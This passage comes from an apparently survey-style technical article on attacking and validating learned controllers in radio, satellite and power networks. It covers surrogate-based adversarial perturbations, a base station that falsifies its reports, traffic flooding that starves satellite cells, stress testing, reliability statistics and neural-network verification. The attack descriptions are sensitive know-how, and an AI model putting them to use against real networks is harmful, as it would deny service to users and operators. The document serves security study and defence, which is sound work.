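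The experiment also does not test the sceptic's point about distortion. The attacker altered the data after the base station had received the signal, so the crafted change was never sent over the air. Gajjar and colleagues cite one study, RAFA, in which crafted radio waveforms misled wireless classifiers without inside access.

Gajjar and colleagues, whose study shares an author with both earlier ones, gave the attacker no knowledge of the model. Their attacker watches the xApp's inputs and outputs, then trains a surrogate to imitate it. On their best surrogate, computing a change for one spectrogram took four seconds. Several more spectrograms arrived in that time, so 87.5% of spectrograms went unaltered. The researchers therefore computed a universal perturbation in advance and added it to every spectrogram. The table gives the xApp's accuracy with every spectrogram altered, ignoring the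 delay.

| Attacker's surrogate | Type of change | Budget 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as the xApp's network | Tailored to each spectrogram | 55% | 22% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| Same design | Universal | 95% | 90% | 73% | 60% | 36% |
| Different design | Tailored to each spectrogram | 92% | 87% | 66% | 40% | 22% |
| Different design | Universal | 99% | 99% | 89% | 75% | 37% |

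At a budget of 0.1, an attacker who knew the network's design and had time to tailor each change reduced the xApp's accuracy to 22%. With only one of these advantages, the attacker left accuracy at about 90%, and with neither, the attacker had almost no effect. The attacker with neither advantage needed a budget of 0.5 to bring accuracy below 50%. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1, so a change of this size can turn a mid-grey pixel black. Chiejina and colleagues could see a change of 0.03 by eye, and an automatic check could look for much larger ones.

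Gajjar and colleagues call their attack comparable to a white-box one, with a difference of only 0.09 in budget. This is hard to reconcile with the earlier white-box attack, which reduced accuracy to zero at a budget of 0.1. They may have compared two universal attacks. However, the four-second delay may be a weaker obstacle than it was in these tests, because a graphics processor could probably do the calculation in well under one second.

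The slower controller gives an attacker more time. Gajjar and colleagues also attacked an rApp that saves power by switching extra cells off when demand is low. The rApp was trained on 40 days of load data, recorded every 15 minutes in a real city network. With the most effective surrogate, a universal perturbation forced the attacker's chosen action in 69% of cases at a budget of 0.5, but in only 15% at 0.1. In an emulated network, the attacker switched off two of six extra cells at a busy time. Their users crowded onto the remaining cell covering the area, and throughput dropped sharply. A rule that never switches off a busy cell would prevent this if it read the load from the base station rather than the altered records.

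The two studies reach different conclusions about *distillation*, a defence that trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of the first. It restored accuracy to at least 96% against Chiejina and colleagues' attacks, but it forced the surrogate-based attack to make only a slightly larger change. Distillation is supposed to hide the slopes that an attacker follows, and Gajjar and colleagues believe it failed because the attacker can follow the surrogate's slopes instead. Adversarial training worked better in their tests, but large enough changes defeated it too.

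### A base station that misreports itself

A certificate proves which base station sent a report, but not that the report is true. This matters when several companies run parts of one network, because a company may be paid for serving another's customers. Aizikovich and colleagues studied a cell operator who falsifies reports to attract more phones. The operator doesn't need to break into anything, because the cell is supposed to report its own figures.

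The experiment uses real open-source O-RAN controller software connected to a simulated radio network with six cells and 50 moving phones. One xApp flags phones with unusual service quality, a second forecasts the quality each phone would get from neighbouring cells, and a third decides whether to move the phones to another cell. The attacker trains a substitute for the forecaster and uses it to find false figures that make a cell look better than it is.

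The rogue cell served 10.61 phones on average, up from 4.27 in a matching run without the attack, while one of its neighbours dropped from 14.34 to 8.21. The paper's abstract gives the gain as "248.5% greater", but 10.61 is 248.5% *of* 4.27, so the increase is 148.5%. When two cells reported false information at once, one rose from 8.97 phones to 13.83 and the other from 4.56 to 11.21.

The forecaster in this study is a vector autoregression rather than a neural network. This linear statistical model predicts each quantity from recent values of all of them. The attack works because the controller relies on data from a party with a reason to lie. Simple exaggeration might have worked just as well, as it did at the Cologne junction, but Aizikovich and colleagues don't report trying it. False throughput figures wouldn't affect a conventional rule that connects each phone to the cell with the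 strongest signal, but such a rule also wouldn't respond to real congestion.

As a defence, they trained a detector that learns how each cell's reports normally relate to those of its neighbours. It caught every false report in the test, and 95.8% of its alarms were correct. These figures and its overall accuracy of 99.2% imply that about 1% of honest reports also raised an alarm. Requiring several suspicious reports in a row removed the false alarms, but the detector then missed some attacks. They don't report testing it against an attacker who knows how it works.

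### Real traffic, reported truthfully

The most serious reply to the sceptic is an attack that uses no false data. *JANUS* (Aviv, Idan and colleagues, 2026) simulated such an attack on satellites in low Earth orbit. Each satellite divides the area below it into 19 cells but can serve only five at a time. Every 20 milliseconds it chooses which cells to serve, based largely on how much traffic is waiting for each.

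The attacker uses ordinary user terminals, each able to send up to 25 Mbit/s, to send data to users in cells that compete with the victim's. The queues for those cells grow, the satellite measures them correctly, and the victim's cell loses its turn. Checking the terminals' identity doesn't help, because they are genuine customer terminals. Small distortions have little effect on the attack, because it depends on the volume of traffic, not an exact pattern.

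Aviv and colleagues tested the attack on KMAX, which ranks cells by an explicit rule, and on a scheduler trained by reinforcement learning. They limited the attack traffic against the learned scheduler to between 0.2 and 5 Gbit/s, but set no such limit for KMAX.

| Measure | KMAX | Learned scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| Victims unserved in one decision, no attack | 25.7% | 25.1% |
| Victims unserved in one decision, under attack | 98.7% | 67.4% at 0.2 Gbit/s, 92.1% at 5 Gbit/s |
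| Average share of decisions without service, over 15 decisions | 98.6% | 74–93% |
| Loss of the victim's data rate over 15 decisions | 99.7% | 78–81% |
| Runs not recovered 0.3 seconds after the attack | 1.2% | 12.5% |

KMAX looks more vulnerable mainly because the attacker could use as much traffic as necessary. Half of the successful attacks on a single KMAX decision needed at least 0.44 Gbit/s, or about 18 terminals. A tenth needed 65.9 Gbit/s or more, which would take over 2,600 terminals.

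By a rough comparison of these figures at equal traffic, the learned scheduler was probably the easier target for a small attacker. If the quarter of KMAX victims who would have gone unserved anyway required no attack traffic, excluding half of the remaining 73% would require up to 0.44 Gbit/s. An attacker with that much traffic could therefore exclude about 62% in total. Under the learned scheduler, an attacker excluded 67% with less than half as much traffic.

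Keeping a victim excluded from KMAX also took a larger attack over time, because a cell's priority rises as its traffic waits. The median attack grew from less than 1 Gbit/s to about 7.5 Gbit/s over 15 decisions, which would take about 300 terminals. Proportional fairness protects a neglected phone in the same way.

Knowing the learned scheduler's weights helped the attacker only slightly. In one test, an attacker without them estimated the traffic from outside and planned the attack on separately trained surrogates. Victims went unserved in about 59% of decisions, compared with 62% when the attacker had the real scheduler and the same traffic estimates. The sceptic's point about secret models holds for the jamming detector but not for the scheduler, probably because any scheduler that responds to demand will favour cells with long queues.

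The most effective defence reserved two of the five beams for the cells that had gone longest without service. Against the strongest attacks, it reduced the share of decisions without service from 99.8% to 23.5% for KMAX, which is roughly the single-decision level with no attack, but only from 91.9% to 49.6% for the learned scheduler. Aviv and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who plans around the defence might recover some of the effect.

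They also acknowledge that a real network would be harder to attack. Traffic might take an unexpected route and arrive too late to affect the intended decision, and the operator might limit each customer's rate or notice the coordinated surge. But the attack remained effective in 15-second simulations, so it doesn't depend on a fraction of a second of lucky timing.

### How much risk learning adds

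JANUS and several of the earlier studies support the sceptic's claim that conventional controllers fail too. Crafted channel gains harmed Tuna and colleagues' analytical power allocation, and a bad radio link made a scheduler with no neural network starve another device. In each case, the change in the inputs or conditions was large enough to make a strong response reasonable.

Learned policies are distinctively vulnerable to small changes, as the 28-centimetre shifts in power allocation showed. Such attacks usually need the most knowledge and precision, and simple output checks can limit the harm. In the cases studied so far, replacing a conventional controller with a learned one therefore seems to add less risk than the attack success rates suggest.

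The satellite results suggest two other disadvantages of learning. The learned scheduler recovered less reliably after an attack, and the same defence protected it less well. The different traffic limits make the first comparison uncertain, but both deserve testing elsewhere. Engineers can also analyse an explicit rule more easily than a learned one. Aviv and colleagues could calculate from KMAX's ranking how much traffic would displace a victim, but they had to search for a successful attack on the learned scheduler. A failed search would not have shown that no attack existed.

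### Attacks outside the laboratory

None of these experiments targeted a learned controller in commercial service. The real telecoms breaches that Gajjar and colleagues cite were more ordinary. A misconfiguration at Virgin Media O2 exposed the locations of customers' devices, intruders at NTT Com accessed information on nearly 18,000 organisations, and malware at SK Telecom led to the leak of almost 27 million user records. A sceptic can reasonably conclude that attackers have easier and more profitable options than misleading a scheduler. But the NTT Com and SK Telecom breaches also show that outsiders get into operators' systems, and some attacks on learned controllers need that access.

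A lack of known attacks would be weak evidence that learned controllers are safe. Few of these controllers have been in commercial use for long, and Ericsson's software runs on the company's own radio hardware, so its record is of little use in judging controllers that share a database with third-party applications. An attack could also go unnoticed. If a cell lost a tenth of its capacity, the operator might blame interference or a busy evening. To tell whether an attack was the cause, the operator would have to record what the policy observed and did, and compare its actions with those of a conventional controller. Lu and colleagues write that policies trained in simulation still need runtime monitoring, among other things, before they are ready for production networks.

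## The view that adversarial testing is sound safety evidence

Supporters of adversarial testing can accept much of the sceptic's case. Even if nobody attacks a learned controller, storms, broken sensors and unlucky coincidences can put it in the same difficult situations that an attacker would choose, and engineers want to find these before the controller goes into service. Ordinary simulation finds them slowly. If one run in a million ends in failure, an engineer who picks conditions at random needs a million runs on average to see the first failure.

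Failures also tend to cluster. If a grid agent loses control after a certain line trips at six o'clock, it will probably also lose control if the line trips five minutes earlier or demand is slightly higher. A directed search can use this to find clusters that random runs would rarely hit, by measuring how close each run came to failure and trying variations of the closest ones. Supporters therefore argue that a directed search finds more failures per test, and that a controller that survives a long search by capable people deserves more trust than one that has only completed a long simulation.

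### Adaptive stress testing

An unrestricted search soon finds failures that no controller could prevent. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into one's lane at the last moment. Learning that this can cause a collision is little help to the designer. Their method, *adaptive stress testing*, instead searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure.

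The tester needs a simulator, a definition of failure and a probability for every disturbance that the simulator can produce. If sₜ is the state of the simulation at step t and xₜ is the disturbance in that step, the task is to

maximise p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × p(x₂ | s₂) × …, subject to the run ending in failure.

Lee and colleagues treat this as a reinforcement learning problem in which the learner chooses the disturbances and the controller under test is part of the environment. At each step, the learner's reward is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so more likely sequences get higher totals. When the run ends, the learner receives a large bonus if there was a failure, and otherwise a penalty equal to the *miss distance*, a measure of how close the run came to failing.

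Suppose a small power grid has a 97% chance of no disturbance in each five-minute step, a 2% chance of a surge in demand and a 1% chance of losing a line. Runs last two steps, and only two sequences cause a blackout. The bonus for a blackout is 100, and the miss distance is the percentage of spare capacity on the busiest line.

| Sequence | Outcome | Chance | Sum of logarithms | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
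| Nothing, nothing | 40% spare capacity | 94% | −0.1 | −40.1 |
| Surge, nothing | 15% spare capacity | 1.9% | −3.9 | −18.9 |
| Surge, line loss | Blackout | 0.02% | −8.5 | 91.5 |
| Line loss, line loss | Blackout | 0.01% | −9.2 | 90.8 |

The search should return the surge followed by a line loss, which is the more likely of the two routes to a blackout. A surge alone also scores much better than a quiet run, which steers the search towards surges before it has found any blackout.

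Realistic simulations have far too many sequences to list. Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the disturbances it has tried. Each run has three stages:

1. The search follows the tree from the start, choosing at each step a disturbance that has led to high totals or that it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, it adds that point and finishes the run with random disturbances.
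3. It adds up the rewards and updates the estimated value of each choice along the way.

After a fixed number of runs, the search returns the best sequence found so far. The method needs no knowledge of the controller's internals, so the controller can be a neural network. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a test of a neural network controller that balances a pole on a moving cart while the search selects the pushes applied to the cart.

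### The search for near collisions

Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. They belonged to the validation team and received the software from the US Federal Aviation Administration in compiled form, with its internal state hidden. The search therefore chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator, and these seeds determined the pilots' manoeuvres. Replaying the same seeds reproduces a run exactly.

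Lee and colleagues searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They drew 100 two-aircraft encounters from a statistical model of US air traffic, ran 2,000 simulations of each, and found a near collision in 18 of the encounters. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. The encounters started from dangerous positions and the search steered the pilots toward near collisions, so the 18% is not a collision rate. Lee and colleagues also report a probability density for each simulated sequence of events, which helps to rank the sequences but is not the probability that one will happen.

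In one case, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that a pilot took to respond, so the pilot began the recommended climb from underneath the other aircraft. Many other cases involved aggressive manoeuvres that pilots rarely make. With three aircraft, the search found encounters in which all three received contradictory coordination messages and the system told them all to fly at the same vertical rate. The developers already knew about this flaw and were working on it, but the search found it independently, which is good evidence that it can find real flaws.

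Lee and colleagues also searched for sequences in which one system fails and another does not. From 2,700 starting encounters, they found 28 near collisions that occurred with ACAS X but not with its predecessor, TCAS, and 39 in the reverse search. These totals overstate the evidence because each search could return up to ten variations of one encounter. Counted by starting encounter, there were 10 cases in which only ACAS X failed and 22 in which only TCAS did, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in 20. But the result agrees with an ordinary simulation of 75 million encounters, in which ACAS X had a 17% lower risk of near collision than TCAS.

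In grid research, the methods most similar to this one are the learned adversaries that Pan and colleagues used to cut lines and Tjhay and colleagues used to corrupt measurements. Neither adversary is rewarded for choosing likely events, so both search for the most damaging sequence rather than the most likely damaging one. An operator with records of past line failures could add a likelihood term to Pan and colleagues' reward and search for the sequence of failures most likely to cause a blackout. This would answer the objection that the cuts are unrealistic, but it would be less informative about sabotage, because a saboteur does not choose lines by how often they fail on their own.

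Koren and colleagues point out that the most likely failure also provides a bound, because every other failure is at most as likely. This bound applies to each sequence separately, not to their combined probability. In the small grid above, the most likely route to a blackout has a chance of 0.02%, while the total chance of a blackout is 0.03%. Over 50 steps with many possible disturbances, a huge number of unlikely sequences could add up to a far higher probability than that of the most likely one. The bound also holds only if the search has found the most likely failure. Koren and colleagues warn that the search can get stuck on a sequence that is only locally best, and that it needs accurate models of everyone involved in the scenario.

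### What a clean test record shows

The search found no near collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues say that either no near collision was reachable in those encounters or the search missed it. Random testing is less efficient, but when it finds no failures, testers can at least use statistics to bound the probability of failure.

Suppose that a controller fails in each trial with the same unknown probability p, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

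(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the *rule of three*. After 500 clean tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 3/500, or 0.6%. If the true probability were higher, the controller would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of passing all 500 tests. Whether 0.6% is good enough depends on the use. At that rate, a base station that divides its power once a second would exceed its limit about 500 times a day.

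The rule also shows how long a test has to be. If a grid controller may cause at most one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, the tester needs about 300 million hours without a failure, or some 34,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made a similar calculation for a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for the first failure is over a million years with one copy under test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

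Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show why regulators set such high targets. Even at a rate of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

One way network operators can shorten the wait is to run the same policy on many base stations. Together, 10,000 stations accumulate 300 million hours in about three and a half years. However, the public is exposed to the untested policy during those years, and the count starts again whenever the operator updates the policy.

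Simulation is more promising for slow systems. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can demonstrate very high reliability if a system makes few decisions and a computer can test each one much faster than real time. A grid controller that acts every five minutes might qualify. If a computer simulates each step in a tenth of a second, 300 million hours of operation take about 11 years to simulate on one machine, or about four days on 1,000 machines. Simulation can speed up testing much less for a scheduler that decides every millisecond.

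Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has moved the limits of testing, but point out that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test set-up is correct and whether the program that judges each run can detect a failure. A wrong relay setting in a grid simulator will be wrong for all 300 million hours. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its top safety integrity level, but notes that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is difficult.

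Supporters can reply that testers also fix the faults they find. These fixes make the system more reliable, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose estimated mean time to failure was 289 units of running time after 6,380 units of testing, and 1,054 after 74,364. Nearly 12 times as much testing raised the estimate less than fourfold, because testers usually find the faults that cause failures most often first.

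A repair can also introduce a new fault, and retraining a neural network is risky because it can change the network's answer to any input. For example, when Pan and colleagues gave their grid agent extra training against random line cuts, it became weaker against cuts chosen by a learned attacker.

### Combining tests with earlier evidence

The rule of three ignores everything except the test record, although engineers usually know something about a controller before they test it. In Bayesian statistics, they express this knowledge as a *prior*, a probability for each possible failure rate, and update it as results come in. Littlewood and Strigini show that an engineer who starts with no knowledge, and then sees t₀ hours without failure, should give the system a probability of

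t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 clean hours, it has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more. A stronger prior gives a better result, but then the prior does most of the work. To claim a median time to failure of a million hours after testing for only 1,000, the engineer essentially has to believe in the million hours from the start.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* is designed to use earlier evidence without overstating it. Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the engineer specifies only those parts of the prior for which there is strong evidence. The method then gives the worst result across all priors that fit this partial description.

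Suppose that earlier evidence justifies 90% confidence that a controller fails at most once in 10,000 uses, and justifies nothing else. The table gives the probability that the controller completes its next 500 uses without failing. The first row comes from Littlewood and Strigini's formula, with uses in place of hours, and the last two come from Salako and Muhammad's.

| Evidence | Probability of 500 further uses without failure |
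|---|---|
| 500 clean tests, no earlier evidence | 50% |
| Earlier evidence only, worst case | 86% |
| Earlier evidence and 500 clean tests, worst case | 93% |
| Earlier evidence and 5,000 clean tests, worst case | 95% |

In the third row, the worst prior puts the remaining 10% of belief on a failure rate of about one in 650. A controller with that rate has a 46% chance of passing 500 tests and is still likely to fail in its next 500 uses. Before the tests, the engineer had to allow for the possibility that the controller always fails, which the clean record has now ruled out. Further tests add little, and no number of them can raise the result above 95.1%, because the earlier evidence is compatible with a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000.

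This is a good reply to the claim that clean tests show almost nothing, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the same approach to self-driving vehicles. But the reply depends on the 90%, which is hard to justify for a newly trained policy. Littlewood and Strigini give another formula, by which n successes in n earlier projects support a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next one will succeed. Eight good controllers out of eight would give 90%. But by the rule of three, it takes about 30,000 clean tests to show that just one of those controllers met the target. The new controller must also closely resemble the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineers have no convincing measure of such similarity.

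The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops this assumption and finds that a long clean record can eventually reduce a cautious engineer's confidence if the earlier evidence is weak. Roughly, a controller with rare, scattered failures would probably have failed at some point in a very long test, while a worse one whose failures come in long bursts might not have. Correlation is a realistic concern in a control loop because a bad switching action can affect the grid for hours, so the 288 steps of a simulated day are not 288 independent tests.

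### When an attacker chooses the inputs

All these figures describe how often a controller fails when conditions in use arise the same way as in the tests. They do not hold against an attacker, who chooses the conditions. In the earlier example with 40 inputs, random changes had about a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching the worst combination. If only that combination causes a failure, the failure rate under random changes is equally low, but an attacker who can compute the policy's slopes may cause the failure at the first attempt.

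Testers can attack the controller themselves and apply the rule of three to the results. If they draw 500 operating conditions at random, attack the controller in each and never succeed, they can say with 95% confidence that the same attack would work in fewer than 0.6% of such conditions. This result is sound, but it covers only one attack, with one budget and one amount of computing time. An attacker can also wait for a condition in which the attack works. On a testbed such as that of Barker and colleagues, where measurements arrive every half second, conditions that make up 0.6% of the total would occur about 43 times an hour.

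Finding no failures is therefore stronger evidence if the testers searched harder. Lee and colleagues' search found no near collision in 82 encounters, but some of these probably contained one, because the search kept finding more as it was given more computing time. Tjhay and colleagues' grid agent withstood the gradient attack, and under random sensor faults it generally kept more than 90% of its normal reward and survival time, except when a new fault began at every step. The agent would have looked robust if they had not also tried the learned attacker, which had more freedom to alter the readings.

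A proof that a method improves safety can still depend on how well an adversary searched for failures. In *Adversarial Behavior Exclusion for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rahman, Liu and Alqahtani (2023) train an adversary to cause safety violations, then train a separate safety policy to behave as differently from it as possible. The safety policy takes over when the adversary's estimates indicate danger. They prove that moving away from the adversary's behaviour reduces the probability of a violation, but the proof assumes that the adversary is optimal and has explored the environment sufficiently. If the adversary missed a way to cause harm, the safety policy was not trained to avoid it.

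Image-recognition researchers have published many defences that passed their designers' tests but later failed against an *adaptive attack*, one designed against that specific defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the model's gradients useless to an attacker, and the paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) described attacks that broke 13 more, even though the designers had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

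Something similar has happened in radio. In 2024 a distillation defence stopped the attacks of Chiejina and colleagues, but a year later it barely hindered the surrogate-based attack of Gajjar and colleagues. Most of the other defences described so far, including Sahay and colleagues' filter and Pan and colleagues' hardened grid agent, have not faced a determined adaptive attack. As recently as 2026, Chung and Zhang tested their voltage controller with two standard attacks.

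Testers can at least check how strong their search is. They can run it on a controller with known failures, such as an earlier version without adversarial training, and count how many it finds. They can also double the computing time. If new failures appear, the original search was too short, and a clean result from it is weak evidence of safety.

### Which claims tests can support

Adversarial tests can support several useful claims under the conditions in the table.

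| Claim | Can tests alone support it? | What the tester has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The controller can fail | Yes, with a single failed run | Replay the run and check that the real system could reach its starting conditions |
| One policy withstands an attack better than another | Yes, for that attack | Give both attacks the same budget and computing time, and tailor each to its target |
| An update has not brought back known failures | Yes | Replay every recorded failure on the new version |
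| The controller's safety margin is no larger than a given value | Yes | Find a failure caused by a change of that size |
| No change within the budget causes a failure | No, unless the tester can try every case | Supply a proof as well |

Checking the starting conditions matters because a simulator can begin from a state that never occurs in practice. In one of the near collisions that occurred only with ACAS X, Lee and colleagues could not tell how the aircraft would have reached their initial positions. Tailoring the attack to the policy matters because a policy can look strong against attacks designed for another, as the KAIST agent did against adversaries trained on other agents. The tester should also run a new search after an update, since a retrained policy may avoid all the recorded failures but have new ones.

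A test can only show that the margin is no larger than some value, and a weak search can put that value far too high. In the earlier two-user example, a linear policy allocated 498 mW against a limit of 500 mW. A tester who increased both reported distances together would see the total rise by 1 mW per metre and conclude that the policy could tolerate errors of up to 2 metres. But if the errors are in opposite directions, the total exceeds the limit at just over 0.4 metres.

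Littlewood and Strigini are sceptical of margins for software in general. A mechanical part usually weakens as its load rises, so an engineer who tests it at twice the expected load learns something about normal use. Software, however, can fail on one combination of inputs and work on all similar combinations. They therefore consider stress testing mainly an aid to debugging. The objection is weaker for a neural network that sets power levels, because its output usually varies continuously with its input. It is stronger for a policy that chooses between switching actions, because a tiny change in a measurement can produce a completely different action.

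Testing can prove the absence of failures when there are few enough cases to try them all. From a given state of the 59-line grid in Pan and colleagues' study, a tester could simulate the loss of each line separately and establish whether any of them causes a blackout in the simulator. But there are about 600 million possible sequences of five line losses, even from one starting state with one pattern of demand. Forged measurements can take any value within the attack budget, so a claim that covers all of them needs a mathematical argument.

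## The view that only proven bounds count

A certified bound covers every input within the budget. Simple arithmetic was enough to prove one for the linear policy with two users. Some engineers and researchers want such bounds for neural networks too, because even a good search can miss harmful inputs.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a set of 60 problems from the yearly competition for programs that verify neural networks. Some of the problems are built around harmful inputs that projected gradient descent has difficulty finding. One entrant, which relies on that attack for its search, found no harmful inputs in the set, while the strongest entrant, α,β-CROWN, found them in 45 problems. However, few networks in use will have harmful inputs that somebody hid on purpose.

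### A bound worked out by hand

Suppose that a small network sets a base station's total power, in milliwatts, to

496.5 + h₁ + h₂, where h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

Here x₁ and x₂ are the errors in two users' reported distances, each between −1 and 1 metre. The limit is again 500 mW. The two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, use the *ReLU* function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

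*Interval bounds* track the range of each quantity through the network. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 2, and the bounds on the total are 496.5 and 500.5 mW. The proof fails because the upper bound is over the limit, even though the total never exceeds 498.5 mW. The first neuron reaches 2 only if x₂ is 1, and the second only if x₂ is −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once. The method doesn't rule out that case because it keeps only each neuron's range, not the inputs that produce it.

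*Polytope* methods keep some of this information by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. When z lies between −2 and 2, max(0, z) never rises above the line z/2 + 1, which joins its two end points. Applying this to both neurons gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, so the total is at most 499.5 mW and the proof succeeds. DeepPoly is a well-known method of this kind. Le and colleagues used the same bounds to attack a scheduler.

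The polytope bound is still 1 mW too high. A verifier can remove this error by treating positive and negative values of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ as separate cases. In each of the four cases the network is exactly linear, and h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 0. None of these can exceed 2, which gives the true maximum of 498.5 mW.

### How large a network can be

Each extra neuron can double the number of cases, so 48 neurons can give about 281 trillion cases, and 300 can give a number with 91 digits. Verifiers can avoid checking each case separately because many neurons stay positive or stay negative over a small range of inputs, and a good bound can settle a large group of cases at once. The best programs alternate between bounding and splitting, a procedure called *branch and bound*.

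In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 94% of 3,373 problems, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties for this network, though some allow changes to only a single pixel. The table gives its results on the problems closest to network control.

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
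|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted power flows | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Computer systems, including video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The drone controller has the fewest parameters, but only two of the 13 ranked programs could prove anything about it, probably because its properties cover wide regions of states instead of small changes around one input. The α,β-CROWN team proposed that problem set and helped propose the one on computer systems, so its program may be particularly well suited to both.

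The power-flow networks predict how to run a grid at the lowest cost, and the properties limit how far a prediction may violate power balance or the limits on lines, generators or voltage when demand changes slightly. The designers adjusted these tolerances until a simple gradient attack found no violation, so the high share of proofs doesn't show that such networks usually meet the limits an operator would set. But verifiers found violations in six problems where the simple attack had found none.

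Verifiers can also be wrong. α,β-CROWN gave one incorrect or unsupported answer in the main track, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The organisers can penalise a false proof only if another program produces a valid counterexample. On one set of 200 problems, a program called ACT claimed to prove every property, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT had given ten wrong answers elsewhere. A false proof would be hard to expose on this set, because its designers had removed most problems with known counterexamples. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, which computers don't use. An engineer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit, and can ask for a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually.

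### Properties of learned network controllers

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) introduced the verification tool whiRL and applied it to three learned controllers. Aurora sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet, Pensieve chooses the resolution of streamed video, and DeepRM assigns jobs to a computing cluster. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) extended the tool and settled several properties that the first version could not.

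| Controller | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Never lowers its rate right after excellent conditions | Fails |
| Aurora | Eventually raises its rate if excellent conditions persist | Proved in seconds |
| Aurora | Eventually lowers its rate if poor conditions persist | Proved in about 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve | Raises the resolution in excellent conditions | Fails |
| Pensieve | Lowers the resolution in poor conditions | Proved in about 20 minutes, under added assumptions |
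| DeepRM | Does not prefer to wait when the cluster is free and the jobs are small | Proved |
| DeepRM | Prefers to wait when the cluster is full | Fails |

These networks are small. Aurora's has 30 inputs, 48 hidden neurons and about 1,500 parameters. The formal properties are also narrower than the descriptions in the table. For Aurora, "poor conditions" means that data leave the sender at least twice as fast as they arrive, while delays stay low. The proof doesn't cover a congested network in which delays grow. For Pensieve, the proof shows only that the policy does not choose the highest resolution. It assumes that recent video segments all took equally long to download, and it checks download times from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds.

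A proved property can even hide a fault. DeepRM satisfied the property of not waiting when the cluster was free, which seems sensible. Amir and colleagues then proved that whenever all the queued jobs are identical, DeepRM prefers starting the second job to waiting, however busy the cluster is. It had satisfied the first property because it had learned to favour one place in the queue. Ordinary testing could have found individual cases of this behaviour, but the proof showed that it happens in every such case.

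When a property fails, a verifier can still bound how badly it fails. Amir and colleagues bounded how far Aurora can wrongly lower its rate by repeatedly halving the gap between a decrease they had proved impossible and one they had shown possible. They also trained several versions of Aurora to similar average rewards and found that the versions made mistakes under different conditions, which comparing average rewards would not have revealed.

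Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, criticise whiRL and similar tools for checking too little of the input space. Somebody has to pick each situation to verify, and a proof about one says nothing about the rest. Their own tool, diffRL, compares two runs of the same policy π, one on an observation x and one on a slightly different observation x + s. For robustness, it checks that

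|π(x) − π(x + s)| ≤ d

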